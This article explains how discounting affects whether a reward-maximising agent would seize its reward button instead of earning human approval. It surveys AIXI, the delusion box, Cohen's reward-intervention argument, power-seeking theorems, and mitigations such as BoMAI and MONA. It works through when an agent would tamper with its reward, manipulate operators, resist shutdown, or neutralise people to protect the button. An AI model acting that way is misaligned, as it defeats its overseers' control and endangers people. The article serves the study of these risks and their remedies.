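# Discounting and the Permanent Reward Source: When a Reward-Maximising Agent Would Rather Hold the Button Than Earn the Press

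## The reward button and the ways of weighing future reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn what to do from a numerical reward. The agent acts, the world responds, and the agent receives a reward that is high when things have gone the way the designer hoped. A reward-maximising agent chooses its actions to collect as much reward as it can over time. This requires a way to weigh early rewards against late ones, in a stream that may never end. The usual method is discounting, which shrinks the weight of a reward by a fixed factor for each step of delay, so a reward at the next step counts for more than the same reward a thousand steps later.

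The discount factor is a minor technical setting in many applications, but it matters much more when the agent can affect where its reward comes from. Suppose people reward an agent by pressing a button whenever they like its work. The agent can earn the presses, or it can try to take control of the button. Writers have disagreed about which a reward-maximiser would choose, and part of the disagreement depends on how the agent weighs a reward now against a reward much later.

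### The agent and the button

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the model in a very general form. At each time step t = 1, 2, 3, and so on, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward rₜ. The history is the record of everything so far, and a policy is a rule that maps every possible history to the next action, or to probabilities over actions. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions are motor movements and data packets, the observations come from cameras and other sensors, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. This convention loses little generality, since multiplying all rewards by the same positive factor, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the best policy.

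Actions have uncertain effects, so a policy can lead to many possible histories. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, define the value of a policy as the average value of those histories, weighted by probability. The agent follows the policy with the highest value. Saying that an agent "prefers" one stream of reward to another means only that the first has a higher value under the agent's formula, and doesn't imply that the agent has feelings.

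The button is part of the agent's environment. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes the hopeful version of the proposal, in which people construct a reward signal meant to express their satisfaction, an algorithm learns to pick the actions that maximise expected reward, and the designers make sure that doing the task brings more reward than the agent could get any other way. The last condition is the problem, because a sufficiently capable agent could take control of the signal, and the scheme works only if doing so brings less reward than doing the task.

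The mathematics treats a press by a satisfied supervisor and a press by the agent's own robotic arm identically. Both enter the sum as rₜ = 1, and Leike sets aside the question of where the signal originates. People will therefore get the work they wanted only if seizing the button produces a worse stream of rewards than doing the work. It might, because seizing the button takes time and can fail, and people may fight back. But if the agent succeeds, its reward no longer depends on anyone's satisfaction. A button held securely for good is what Boutilier and colleagues, writing about decision problems, call an absorbing state, which the system never leaves once it has entered it. In this case, the state gives full reward at every step.

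### Four formulas

Two simple reward streams show how the formulas differ. The first gives a reward of 1 at every step, as if the button were held down. The second gives 1 at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on, and 0 in between, as if a supervisor approved every tenth piece of work.

The discounted sum multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ⁻¹, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1:

V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

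For the steady stream this is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). The tenth-step stream gives γ⁹ + γ¹⁹ + γ²⁹ + …. Each term is γ¹⁰ times the one before, so the sum is γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰). Many authors multiply the sum by 1 − γ, as Hutter (2006) does in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*. This puts every value back between 0 and 1 and doesn't change how policies rank, because for a given γ it multiplies all their values by the same factor.

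The undiscounted total drops the weights:

S = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

Both streams now add up to infinity, the steady one merely getting there faster, and a ranking needs some further rule.

A finite horizon keeps the plain sum but stops it after m steps:

Sₘ = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ

With m = 100 the streams are worth 100 and 10, but with m = 9 they are worth 9 and 0, so their values depend heavily on the choice of m. Hutter notes that the natural choice is the agent's lifespan, but its makers often do not know that in advance, since how long they let a system run may depend on how well it performs. The sum also gives the same weight to a reward at step 1 and a reward at step m.

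The average reward divides the running total by the number of steps and takes the limit:

U = lim (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)/m, as m grows without bound

The steady stream has an average of 1, and the tenth-step stream has an average of 1/10. Some streams have no average because their running average never settles. Hutter's example has one step with reward, two without, four with, eight without, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. Its running average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and about 2/3.

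| Way of weighing | Reward 1 at every step | Reward 1 at every tenth step |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 0.59 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | 100 | 9.55 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.999 | 1,000 | 99.55 |
| Undiscounted total | infinite | infinite |
| Finite horizon, m = 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Average reward | 1 | 0.1 |

The steady stream is never worth less than the intermittent one, though the difference varies with γ. At γ = 0.9, the intermittent stream is worth less than a single immediate reward, because its first reward arrives nine steps late and is discounted by more than 60 per cent.

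### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

A discount factor is hard to picture, and a length of time is easier. Hutter defines the effective horizon as the smallest delay beyond which at most half of the total weight remains. Under a constant factor γ the weights from now on add up to 1/(1 − γ), and the weights from h steps on add up to γʰ/(1 − γ) (h counts steps here and only here). The share that remains is therefore γʰ. Setting γʰ = 1/2 and solving gives

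effective horizon = ln 2 / ln(1/γ)

and, rounded up to whole steps:

- γ = 0.9 gives 7 steps
- γ = 0.99 gives 69 steps
- γ = 0.999 gives 693 steps

Adding another nine to γ, such as going from 0.99 to 0.999, makes the agent look about ten times as far ahead. This distance stays the same throughout the agent's life. An agent with γ = 0.99 looks 69 steps ahead at both step 1 and step 10,000.

Half of the total weight lies beyond the effective horizon, so reward there still counts. Leike uses a more general version in which any small share ε can replace one half. With ε set to 1 per cent, the horizon is 44 steps for γ = 0.9, 459 for γ = 0.99 and 4,603 for γ = 0.999. Another common shorthand is 1/(1 − γ), which gives 10, 100 and 1,000 steps for the same three factors. Hutter calls it the quasi-horizon, and a little over a third of the weight lies beyond it. Statements about how far the same agent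 "looks ahead" can therefore differ by a factor of six or seven, depending on the definition of the horizon.

The horizon is also measured in steps, so its duration depends on how often the agent acts. 693 steps last about 70 seconds for an agent that acts ten times a second and almost two years for one that acts once a day. Whether γ = 0.999 makes an agent patient depends on what it could do in that many steps. Hutter makes a similar point with games, noting that a horizon of five is enough for tic-tac-toe but too short for chess. He adds that for every horizon, some task needs a longer one.

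### Why discount at all

The simplest reason to discount is convenience. If no single reward exceeds 1, the discounted sum cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so every policy has a finite value and any two policies can be compared. Leike introduces discounting to avoid the technical problem that an infinite sum may diverge. Boutilier and colleagues call it a simple and elegant way to keep values bounded, but warn that a modeller should still verify that it suits the problem. Convenience doesn't determine which discount factor to use, since 0.9 and 0.999 both make the sum finite even though their horizons differ by a factor of 100.

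A discount factor can also represent the probability that the process continues after each step. Suppose a robot breaks down with probability 1 − γ after each step. It collects the reward at step t only if it has survived the previous t − 1 steps, which has probability γᵗ⁻¹. The expected undiscounted total of its rewards is therefore r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, which is the discounted sum. On this interpretation, an agent with γ = 0.99 has no inherent preference for earlier rewards. It weights all rewards equally and expects to collect about a hundred of them before it breaks down.

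Discounting can also reflect a real preference for sooner reward. Leike describes the discount function as a measure of how much the agent prefers reward now to reward later. Economists justify discounting money on the grounds that money received sooner can earn a return in the meantime. Boutilier and colleagues mention this justification, with the proviso that the reward must be something one can invest. A button press can't be invested, so this justification doesn't apply to an agent whose only goal is the reward number, and its preference for sooner reward is just part of what it maximises.

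All three reasons lead to the same formula, and the difference between them matters only if the agent can affect its stream of reward, as it could by seizing its button. If γ is the chance of surviving another step, the agent's actions can change it, because a robot that guards itself well breaks down less often, whereas a preference stays the same when the agent controls the button. It is safer to use γ only for the agent's own weighting and separate symbols for the risks in the world.

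### The choice in symbols

An agent that cooperates works for approval and receives an average reward of p per step. If its supervisor approves every tenth piece of work, p = 0.1. Seizing the button takes d steps of preparation and succeeds with probability q, after which the agent receives reward 1 at every step. In the simplest version, the agent receives nothing while it prepares and nothing after a failure, assuming that people who catch it trying will stop pressing the button. In real cases the agent might do better, by preparing quietly while still collecting approval or by getting only a warning when caught.

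Either stream can end. The hazard rate of approval, h, is the chance per step that approval ends for good because people lose interest, close the project or replace the agent. The hazard rate of a seized source, h′, is the chance per step that the source ends for good because the button wears out, the power fails or someone takes it back. A hazard of 0.01 per step reduces the weight of later reward just as a discount factor of 0.99 does, and an agent can face both at once. The definitions leave open whether h′ is smaller than h. An agent in control of the button can protect it, but seizing it may also turn people against an agent they would otherwise have left running.

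### How the question arose

The worry goes back at least to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) recounts how his work in the early 2000s led up to a 2005 book and its model of an ideal agent, AIXI. AIXI considers all computable hypotheses about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected sum of future reward. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* credits Hutter with discussing the possibility that such agents maximise reward by corrupting its source.

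Hutter's remark in his 2005 book is more hedged than its later reputation suggests. He writes that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, which he regards as a problem with any intelligence superior to humans. Where there are no people to manipulate, AIXI might hack into its reward feedback directly. He doubts that it would, because doing so is unlikely to help its long-term survival, and compares this to most people's avoidance of hard drugs. In the symbols above, his doubt depends on h′ being larger than h, meaning that an agent that feeds itself reward will not last as long. That may be true of an agent that stops attending to the world once it has its reward. It seems less likely for one that holds the button and goes on defending it, since an agent maximising a sum of future reward has every reason to keep itself working.

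In 2012 this question led to a dispute on LessWrong, a discussion site with a strong interest in AI risk. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, was answering Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested building AI as a tool that displays plans and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky claimed that Hutter had come to realise, after talks with people from the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, that AIXI would "kill off its users and seize control of its reward button". A commenter wrote to Hutter, who denied having said this and called these mainly open questions. Yudkowsky agreed that the denial should be posted and acknowledged that he might be misremembering. He recalled fairly strongly, however, that Hutter had responded to the worry by describing a variant of AIXI with an extremely steep discount, which would stay in its box pressing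 its button as long as it expected no disturbance in the next five seconds. One person's recollection of a conversation can't establish what Hutter proposed, but it shows that by 2012 people were already considering steep discounting as a safeguard.

Commenters on the site also disagreed about how AIXI would value the button. One argued that AIXI would look for a way to get it pressed once, and that holding it forever had no value for AIXI. Another replied, correctly, that Hutter defines AIXI's task as maximising the sum of future rewards. Every further step of reward adds to that sum, so if each step gives a reward of 1, holding the button down for 100 steps is worth 100 and a single press is worth 1. Discounting narrows the gap but doesn't close it. At γ = 0.9, holding the button is worth about 10 and an immediate single press is still worth 1.

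The sceptic's claim would be true of a different agent, one that scores 1 if its button is ever pressed and 0 otherwise. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post recommended such a single-step reward instead of the sum, arguing that it would leave much less room for unintended behaviour. The sceptic was also partly right about the word "forever", because an agent with γ = 0.9 that holds the button for 44 steps secures 99 per cent of what it would get by holding it for all time. Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discussed an agent whose goal is its time-discounted future reward.

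## The view that a patient agent prefers the permanent source

In a wide range of cases, an agent that looks far ahead should accept a long and risky effort to secure a permanent source of reward, while an agent that looks only a few steps ahead should keep earning approval. The obvious reason is that a permanent source yields more reward the further ahead the agent looks, but this reason fails whenever approval could also continue forever.

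### Two endless streams

Suppose that neither approval nor a seized button ever stops paying. Cooperation brings p at every step, and its discounted sum is

cooperation = p/(1 − γ)

Seizing pays nothing during the d steps of preparation. Full reward then starts at step d + 1, which has weight γᵈ, but only with probability q, so

seizing = qγᵈ/(1 − γ)

Both values contain the factor 1/(1 − γ), which therefore cancels when the agent compares them. The agent seizes only if

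qγᵈ > p

If a supervisor approves every tenth piece of work (p = 0.1), and seizing the reward source takes 100 steps of preparation with an even chance of success (q = 0.5), the agent is indifferent between cooperating and seizing when γ¹⁰⁰ = 0.2, or γ ≈ 0.984. It cooperates at γ = 0.95, where cooperation is worth 2 and seizing about 0.06, but seizes at γ = 0.99, where cooperation is worth 10 and seizing about 18.3.

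A patient agent is more willing to wait for the permanent source because it discounts later reward less, but it doesn't need to be very patient. At the threshold, its effective horizon, the time over which discounting halves the weight of reward, is about 43 steps. It will go without reward for more than twice that long because the expected reward per step afterwards is five times what it gets from approval. Each doubling of q/p lets the agent accept one more effective horizon of preparation.

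If the supervisor instead approves nine pieces of work in ten (p = 0.9), seizing the button is better only if 0.5 × γ¹⁰⁰ exceeds 0.9, which is impossible because γ¹⁰⁰ can't exceed 1. The agent therefore cooperates at every discount factor, including 0.999999. Holding the button would raise its reward from 0.9 to 1 per step, which isn't worth an even chance of losing everything. The button's permanence gives it no advantage, because the supervisor's approval also continues indefinitely. As γ approaches 1, the delay stops mattering and the agent just compares q with p.

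Generous approval is therefore a safeguard in this version of the choice, but only while the agent's chance of success stays low. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that change the process that determines their reward. They don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward function to work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. A more capable agent has a higher q and probably a smaller d. With p = 0.1 again, an agent that needs only 10 steps and succeeds nine times in ten has a threshold of about 0.80. The agent with γ = 0.95 that used to cooperate would now seize, though it is no more patient than before.

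### When approval can end

Suppose instead that approval has a hazard rate of h, while the seized source never ends (h′ = 0). The hazard acts as a second discount factor of 1 − h, so

cooperation = p/(1 − γ(1 − h))

This value stays finite however patient the agent is. As γ approaches 1, it approaches p/h, the reward per step times the average number of steps that approval lasts. The value of seizing is still qγᵈ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

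The table gives results for a generous supervisor (p = 0.9), approval that lasts 1,000 steps on average (h = 0.001), 100 steps of preparation, and a seizure attempt that fails 99 times in 100 (q = 0.01).

| Discount factor | Cooperation | Seizing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82 | 0.4 |
| 0.999 | 450 | 9 |
| 0.9999 | 818 | 99 |
| 0.99999 | 891 | 999 |
| 0.999999 | 899 | 9,999 |

The agent cooperates at γ = 0.9999 and seizes at γ = 0.99999. Without the hazard it would cooperate at every γ, since 0.01 is far below 0.9. It seizes at the higher γ because the reward from seizing outlasts the reward from approval, and only a patient agent gives much weight to the period after approval would have ended.

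The agent in this example needs considerable patience. The two values cross at γ ≈ 0.999989, an effective horizon of roughly 62,000 steps, or about 60 times as long as approval lasts on average. That is 17 hours for an agent that acts once a second and 170 years for one that acts once a day. For γ close to 1, the agent seizes roughly when 1 − γ is smaller than qh/p, so an agent with ten times the chance of success needs only about a tenth of the horizon.

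This is the best argument for the view, but it depends on the seized source lasting longer than approval. If both ended at the same rate, the common factor would cancel again and the agent would still be comparing qγᵈ with p. There is some reason to expect the seized source to last longer, because many of the events that end approval are decisions by people, and people can no longer make those decisions once the agent controls its button.

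A small experiment illustrates the part of the argument about delay. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes a planner modelled on AIXI that could take an instant reward or work towards a delayed one. Its discount function gave distant reward more relative weight as the agent grew older. For about 100 steps the planner took only the instant reward. It then began to collect the delayed reward occasionally, returned to the instant one for shorter and shorter spells, and finally pursued the delayed reward all the time. Because the delayed reward was an intended part of the task, the experiment shows a planner becoming willing to wait but does not test whether it would take a risk or act against its supervisors.

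### A button within reach

An agent that already controls its reward button faces a different choice from one that must fight for control. Ring and Orseau studied the first, easier case in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They gave several idealised agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, and part of each action is a program for the box to run. The box initially passes everything on unchanged. Since the reward is part of the observation, a reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to replace the reward with 1.

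Their reinforcement-learning agent gives full weight to every reward in the next m steps and none to anything later. This is a finite horizon that moves forward with the agent, and Ring and Orseau say that their argument also covers other computable ways of weighing the future. The agent doesn't know for sure that the box exists. Call its probability P, and let r̄ be the reward per step that the agent expects if it leaves an existing box alone. Measured per step, using the box is worth more than P, because the agent gets full reward if the box is there. Leaving it alone is worth less than Pr̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that the agent would earn full reward in a world without a box. Comparing the two, Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent uses the box at the latest when

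P > 1/(2 − r̄)

As in the derivation above, an agent that expects more reward from honest work needs to be more confident that the box exists before it uses it. An agent that expects 0.1 per step from honest work uses the box once it is 53 per cent sure that the box exists, while one that expects 0.9 may wait until it is 91 per cent sure.

But neither m nor a discount factor appears in the threshold. The box works at once, so d = 0, and an impatient agent has as much reason to use it as a patient one. Even an agent with a horizon of a single step would use it. The argument therefore supports the claim that reward-maximisers take control of their reward when they can, but not the claim that patience makes them do so. Patience matters when it takes time to prepare for control or to discover that control is possible. Ring and Orseau leave out the discovery by assuming that the agent has already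 explored enough to believe in the box.

### Finding out where reward comes from

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, start with an agent that has not yet made this discovery. They argue that an agent that learns its goal from a signal can't tell the signal from what it is supposed to represent. If people give the agent a large reward to show that they are satisfied, it may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute this conclusion.

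Michael Cohen explained the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. From past experience, the agent can't tell whether its reward is the number on the display or the number the camera sees. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, and the agent learns that it will get the most reward by controlling what the camera sees.

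Cohen needs six assumptions to get from this example to an agent that takes control of its reward by force:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- It doesn't begin with a strong bias towards the hypothesis that its designers intended.
- It can test the hypotheses at little cost.
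- With a rich enough choice of actions, taking control of the reward is probably possible.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent in a contest that it is possible to win.

The list leaves out a long horizon, which determines whether the agent gives up little by running the test. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards has little time to use what it learns, and each step of an experiment takes up a fifth of the time it cares about. Cohen said that the argument depends on "fairly long time horizons", and that an agent with a severe enough discount shouldn't behave this way. In his view, switching from a sum to the average reward wouldn't prevent the behaviour. The average puts no weight on any finite period of preparation, so an agent that maximises it loses nothing by running any test that ends.

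The discount factor γ can determine whether an agent tests for a better source of reward. Suppose that running a test means giving up one step of approval, worth 0.9, and has a one in a hundred chance of revealing a way to raise the reward from 0.9 to 1 at every later step. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.1 × γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this is about 0.1, less than the 0.9 given up, so the agent skips the test and keeps earning approval without ever learning of the alternative. At γ = 0.999 the expected gain is about 1, so the agent runs the test.

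An agent with a longer horizon also has to do more to protect its reward. The interviewers suggested that an agent clever enough to take over the world could more easily rewrite the memory cell that stores its reward. Cohen replied that an agent that did only this could expect people to shut it down, perhaps the next day, and would lose all later reward. To secure long-term reward, it would also have to stop people from intervening. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* had already described such an agent, which secures maximal reward by taking over the world and neutralising every intelligent threat to its position.

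Cohen presents the argument as conditional, so that uncertainty about the future becomes uncertainty about whether its assumptions hold. Some of them can fail. He expects a chess program to strongly favour the intended hypothesis, "I get reward for winning at chess", because it is much simpler than one describing the Earth with a computer on it that scores chess games. He has also designed an agent that doesn't explore in the way the argument requires. He considers it open whether people will build agents that plan over long periods or use only short-sighted ones. The argument applies only to agents that pursue reward, and some researchers doubt that training produces such agents.

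When the other side is humanity, the argument depends heavily on the assumption that the agent is likely to win, meaning that q is high. If q were low, the agent would need either a poor alternative or a great deal of patience to prefer the permanent source, as in the example with one chance in a hundred. Cohen himself doubted that the argument would hold for less capable agents, since people would switch off an agent that did anything alarming without being able to take over.

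### Power at different discount factors

The button is a single example, and Alexander Turner's work asks whether patience favours control for goals in general. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power in a given state as its ability to achieve a wide range of goals from there. They imagine many possible reward functions, work out the best that the agent could do under each, and take the average:

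POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest discounted sum of rewards the agent can get starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't change. E is the average over reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

One of their examples comes close to the difference between visiting a source of reward and holding it. Each state has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the agent may be in one of three positions:

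- In a dead end, the agent can only stay where it is. Its power is 1/2 at every γ, the average of a single draw.
- With a lasting option, the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and remain there. Its power is 2/3 at every γ, the average of the higher of two draws.
- With a temporary option, the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring state, but must come straight back after each visit. Its power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

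At γ = 0, the temporary option gives a power of 2/3, the same as the lasting one, because an agent that cares only about the next step gains nothing from being able to stay. The temporary option's power falls to 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and to 0.58 as γ approaches 1, so a more patient agent gains more from an option it can keep.

Turner and colleagues prove that, for most ways of distributing reward over the states, the position with the lasting option has at least as much power as the one with the temporary option at every γ from 0 to 1. Patience can therefore change the size of the gap but not which position is favoured. They also prove that, when agents maximise average reward, most reward functions favour moving towards larger sets of states in which the agent could remain permanently. Turner (2022) notes in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that power-seeking depends on the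 discount factor, and that greedier policies might gather short-term power while Blackwell optimal ones gather long-term power. On this account, an impatient agent may still want power, but of a kind that brings reward sooner.

These results concern optimal policies, which choose the best action in every state. Turner and colleagues leave the policies that training produces to later work, and they make no claim about when large AI systems might seek power. Turner's thesis derives similar tendencies for a wide range of other decision procedures. The theorems also apply to most reward functions, but not all. A function that gives reward only in the dead end makes going there optimal, and if that is the only function one considers, the dead end has the most power. When the reward function is known, as it is for an agent rewarded through a button, directly comparing cooperation with seizing the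 button is more informative than a result about most reward functions.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises a broader doubt about arguments of this kind. An agent with many goals won't necessarily try to stay in operation just because doing so helps with one of them, since it may also care about human preferences or well-being. This objection has less force against an agent that by definition maximises only reward. Thorstad also points out that an argument about catastrophe has to cover the situations in which the agent's actions would be catastrophic, and that a catastrophe would badly set back many goals. The goal of holding a button could be among them if the button runs on electricity that people generate and parts that people make. In that case, a disaster for those people would raise h′, and a patient agent would have more to lose from that than an impatient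 one.

### After the agent has the button

It is unclear whether an agent already receiving the maximum reward would do anything besides press the button. An online commenter quoted Orseau as listing three possibilities. The agent might just keep pressing, because every plan that includes pressing yields the same maximal reward. It might build a spaceship and leave for somewhere with plenty of solar energy. Or it might kill all humans so that nobody could ever switch it off.

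The commenter thought that AIXI would keep pressing until its electricity ran out. He argued that AIXI can plan far ahead but has no notion that a particular machine is itself, so it doesn't expect its reward to stop when someone unplugs that machine. Another commenter answered that any agent that cares about future reward has a reason to look after the future.

The argument for doing nothing further works only if all the plans are equally likely to keep the reward coming. If one plan leaves the button exposed and another protects it, they differ in expected reward even though both give a reward of 1 today. AIXI's lack of a self might make it miss a danger to the computer on which it runs. But it could still learn that people sometimes take buttons away, because that happens in the world it observes, and it would have a reason to prevent it.

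Ring and Orseau dealt with that gap by making the agent's code part of the environment, where other things can change it. In the special case they analyse, the environment can replace the agent with a "simpleton" that always sets the delusion box to give a reward of 0. The agent gets full reward exactly as long as its original code survives, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. They show this for an agent that knows its environment completely, and expect a learning agent to behave similarly in the long run. They also compare the agent's use of the box with human drug use, the comparison behind Hutter's doubt that AIXI would hack its reward. They note that the agent, unlike the human, can still reason and receive information about the world, so it can keep watching for threats.

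Even a very impatient agent would want protection if it had to give up nothing to get it. Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its off switch. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably act to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the switch is left unpressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the switch. An agent that gets full reward at every step prefers to stay on at every γ above 0, so under Thornley's assumptions it would interfere however impatient it was.

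The discount factor matters when protection requires a sacrifice, such as time away from the button. With a hazard of h′ per step, holding the button is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − h′)). Suppose better defences cut the hazard from 0.001 to 0.0001. At γ = 0.9, the value rises from 9.91 to 9.99, so the agent would give up less than a tenth of one press for them. At γ = 0.9999, it rises from 909 to 5,000, so the defences are worth about 4,000 immediate presses.

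Cohen expects an advanced agent to keep protecting its reward even when the remaining risk is tiny. When his interviewer suggested that an agent could seal itself in and feed its camera pieces of paper, he asked what would happen if a comet came. He said that an agent that could raise its chance of maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ would do so. People are reluctant to spend energy on such small improvements, but the agent would not be, unless its designers found a way to build in that reluctance. It would put every available resource into protecting its reward, while people would still want some of the energy for growing food.

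The strength of that motive depends on γ. If the agent would lose all future reward by failing, the improvement in Cohen's example is worth nine ten-millionths of a million years of reward to an agent that doesn't discount, or almost eleven months of continuous pressing. For an agent with γ = 0.99, all future reward is worth at most 100 presses, so the same improvement is worth less than a ten-thousandth of one press.

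## The view that impatience makes human approval the better bargain

An agent that gives little weight to the distant future gains little from a permanent source of reward, and it may go without approval while it tries to seize one. Several proposals therefore shorten the period the agent cares about, or satisfy the agent so quickly that it has little left to gain. These proposals remove most of the appeal of permanence, but an agent can have other reasons to seize its reward, and short horizons address those less well.

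### Tokens that lose their value

*Reward button alignment*, an essay on controlling an AI through a button, quotes at length an early proposal of this kind from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom suggests rewarding the AI with "cryptographic reward tokens", secret strings of numbers that serve as keys to ciphers inside its motivation system. The designers generate the strings before they build the AI, so it can't produce a token by tampering with its own inputs. People keep the strings where they can quickly destroy them if the AI tries to take them, and hand out tokens at a steady rate while it cooperates.

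Each token is worth much less to the AI than the one before. The first gives it 99 per cent of its maximum possible utility (the number it maximises on average), the second gives 99 per cent of what remains, and so on. On a scale from 0 to 1, successive tokens are worth 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.000099. Bostrom concludes that the AI would always cooperate if it believed that defecting carried at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next token and cooperating carried a risk below 1 per cent.

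The arithmetic works if a lost token ends the stream. An AI that cooperates has a probability above 0.99 of getting the next token, which is worth 0.99, so cooperation is worth at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. An AI that defects has at most a 0.98 chance of receiving anything, and all the tokens together are worth 1, so defection is worth at most 0.98. The margin is narrow, but it doesn't depend on how many tokens the AI could seize, because all the tokens after the first add at most 0.01. The same comparison holds after every token, since both values shrink by a factor of a hundred and their ratio stays the same.

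Bostrom is right to put "discount rate" in quotation marks when he describes this, because the AI's utility depends on how many tokens it gets, not when. A first token is worth 0.99 whether it arrives today or in a thousand years, so the argument weakens if the AI can still win tokens after losing one.

Suppose people who mean to pay have a 1 per cent chance, before each token, of closing the project for good. Cooperation is then worth about 0.990. An AI that defects has a 2 per cent chance of losing the next token, but suppose that when it does, it still seizes the whole supply later nine times in ten. It then ends up with nothing only 0.2 per cent of the time, so defection is worth up to 0.998, and the AI defects. An agent that discounted time just as steeply, with γ = 0.01 per step, would still cooperate, because a supply that starts one step late is worth only a hundredth as much to it,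 and defection comes to about 0.980.

Neither kind of agent cooperates if it thinks that seizing the tokens is the safer way to get the next one. Bostrom notes that the AI might doubt its operator, who could change his mind, raise the standard, overlook good work or become incapacitated. Together these risks might exceed the risk of trying to seize control. He adds that the scheme presupposes people can tell whether the AI's results are good for them. *Reward button alignment* considers the passage dated, since designers can't simply give a modern AI a chosen utility function. It argues that current training methods could make the core of the idea work, but that even then tokens would be only slightly better than a button on a wall.

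### An agent that stops counting at the door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* directly limits how far ahead its agent plans. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), works in episodes with a fixed number of steps. It chooses each action to maximise the undiscounted sum of rewards in the current episode, ignoring rewards in later episodes.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. While the door is closed, no information can leave the room. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer first ends the episode by assigning a reward of 0 to every remaining step. BoMAI can therefore affect the outside world only through an operator who has left, and by then it has received every reward it is designed to maximise. Any power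 it gained outside the room would come too late to increase those rewards.

The design needs both the room and the episodes. An episodic agent with an internet connection might reach the outside world and return to its own reward before the episode ended. A boxed agent that cared about all future reward would have an incentive to get the operator to carry out its plans after leaving. Inside the room, BoMAI still has an incentive to offer solutions that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct, and to keep the operator from opening the door early. It might also threaten to cause damage outside, but the paper argues that such a threat would be hard to make credible, since the operator could defeat it by leaving and doing nothing.

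BoMAI also faces the ambiguity in Cohen's example of the display and the camera. Its reward could be the number the operator typed or the number stored in the computer's memory. If it believed its reward was the stored number, it might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the memory.

To discourage this, the designers bias BoMAI against models of the world that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model that links reward to events outside the room needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model without that link. On this assumption, they prove that as the penalty on memory increases, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1.

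The proof covers the long run, and the paper gives only informal reasons to expect safe behaviour before then. The assumption about memory rests on slight evidence from a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, where the better programs for larger environments used more memory than those for smaller ones. BoMAI is also far too demanding to build, because it has to consider models of the entire world. The underlying idea doesn't depend on these details. If control can only start to bring reward after the agent stops counting reward, the agent gains nothing from it, however permanent it is.

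### Letting the overseer look ahead

Many useful tasks take longer than an agent with a short horizon can plan for. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way for people to supply the missing foresight. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the training works as follows:

1. The agent takes one action.
2. An overseer estimates how much the action helps with the rest of the task, without waiting to see what happens.
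3. The training algorithm adds this approval to any immediate reward and adjusts the agent according to that sum alone.
4. It treats the next action as a separate problem, so that no later reward counts in favour of an earlier action.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards of all later steps. MONA credits it with rᴵ + rᴬ, where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. Mathematically, this is training with γ = 0 and an extra reward for actions that look promising.

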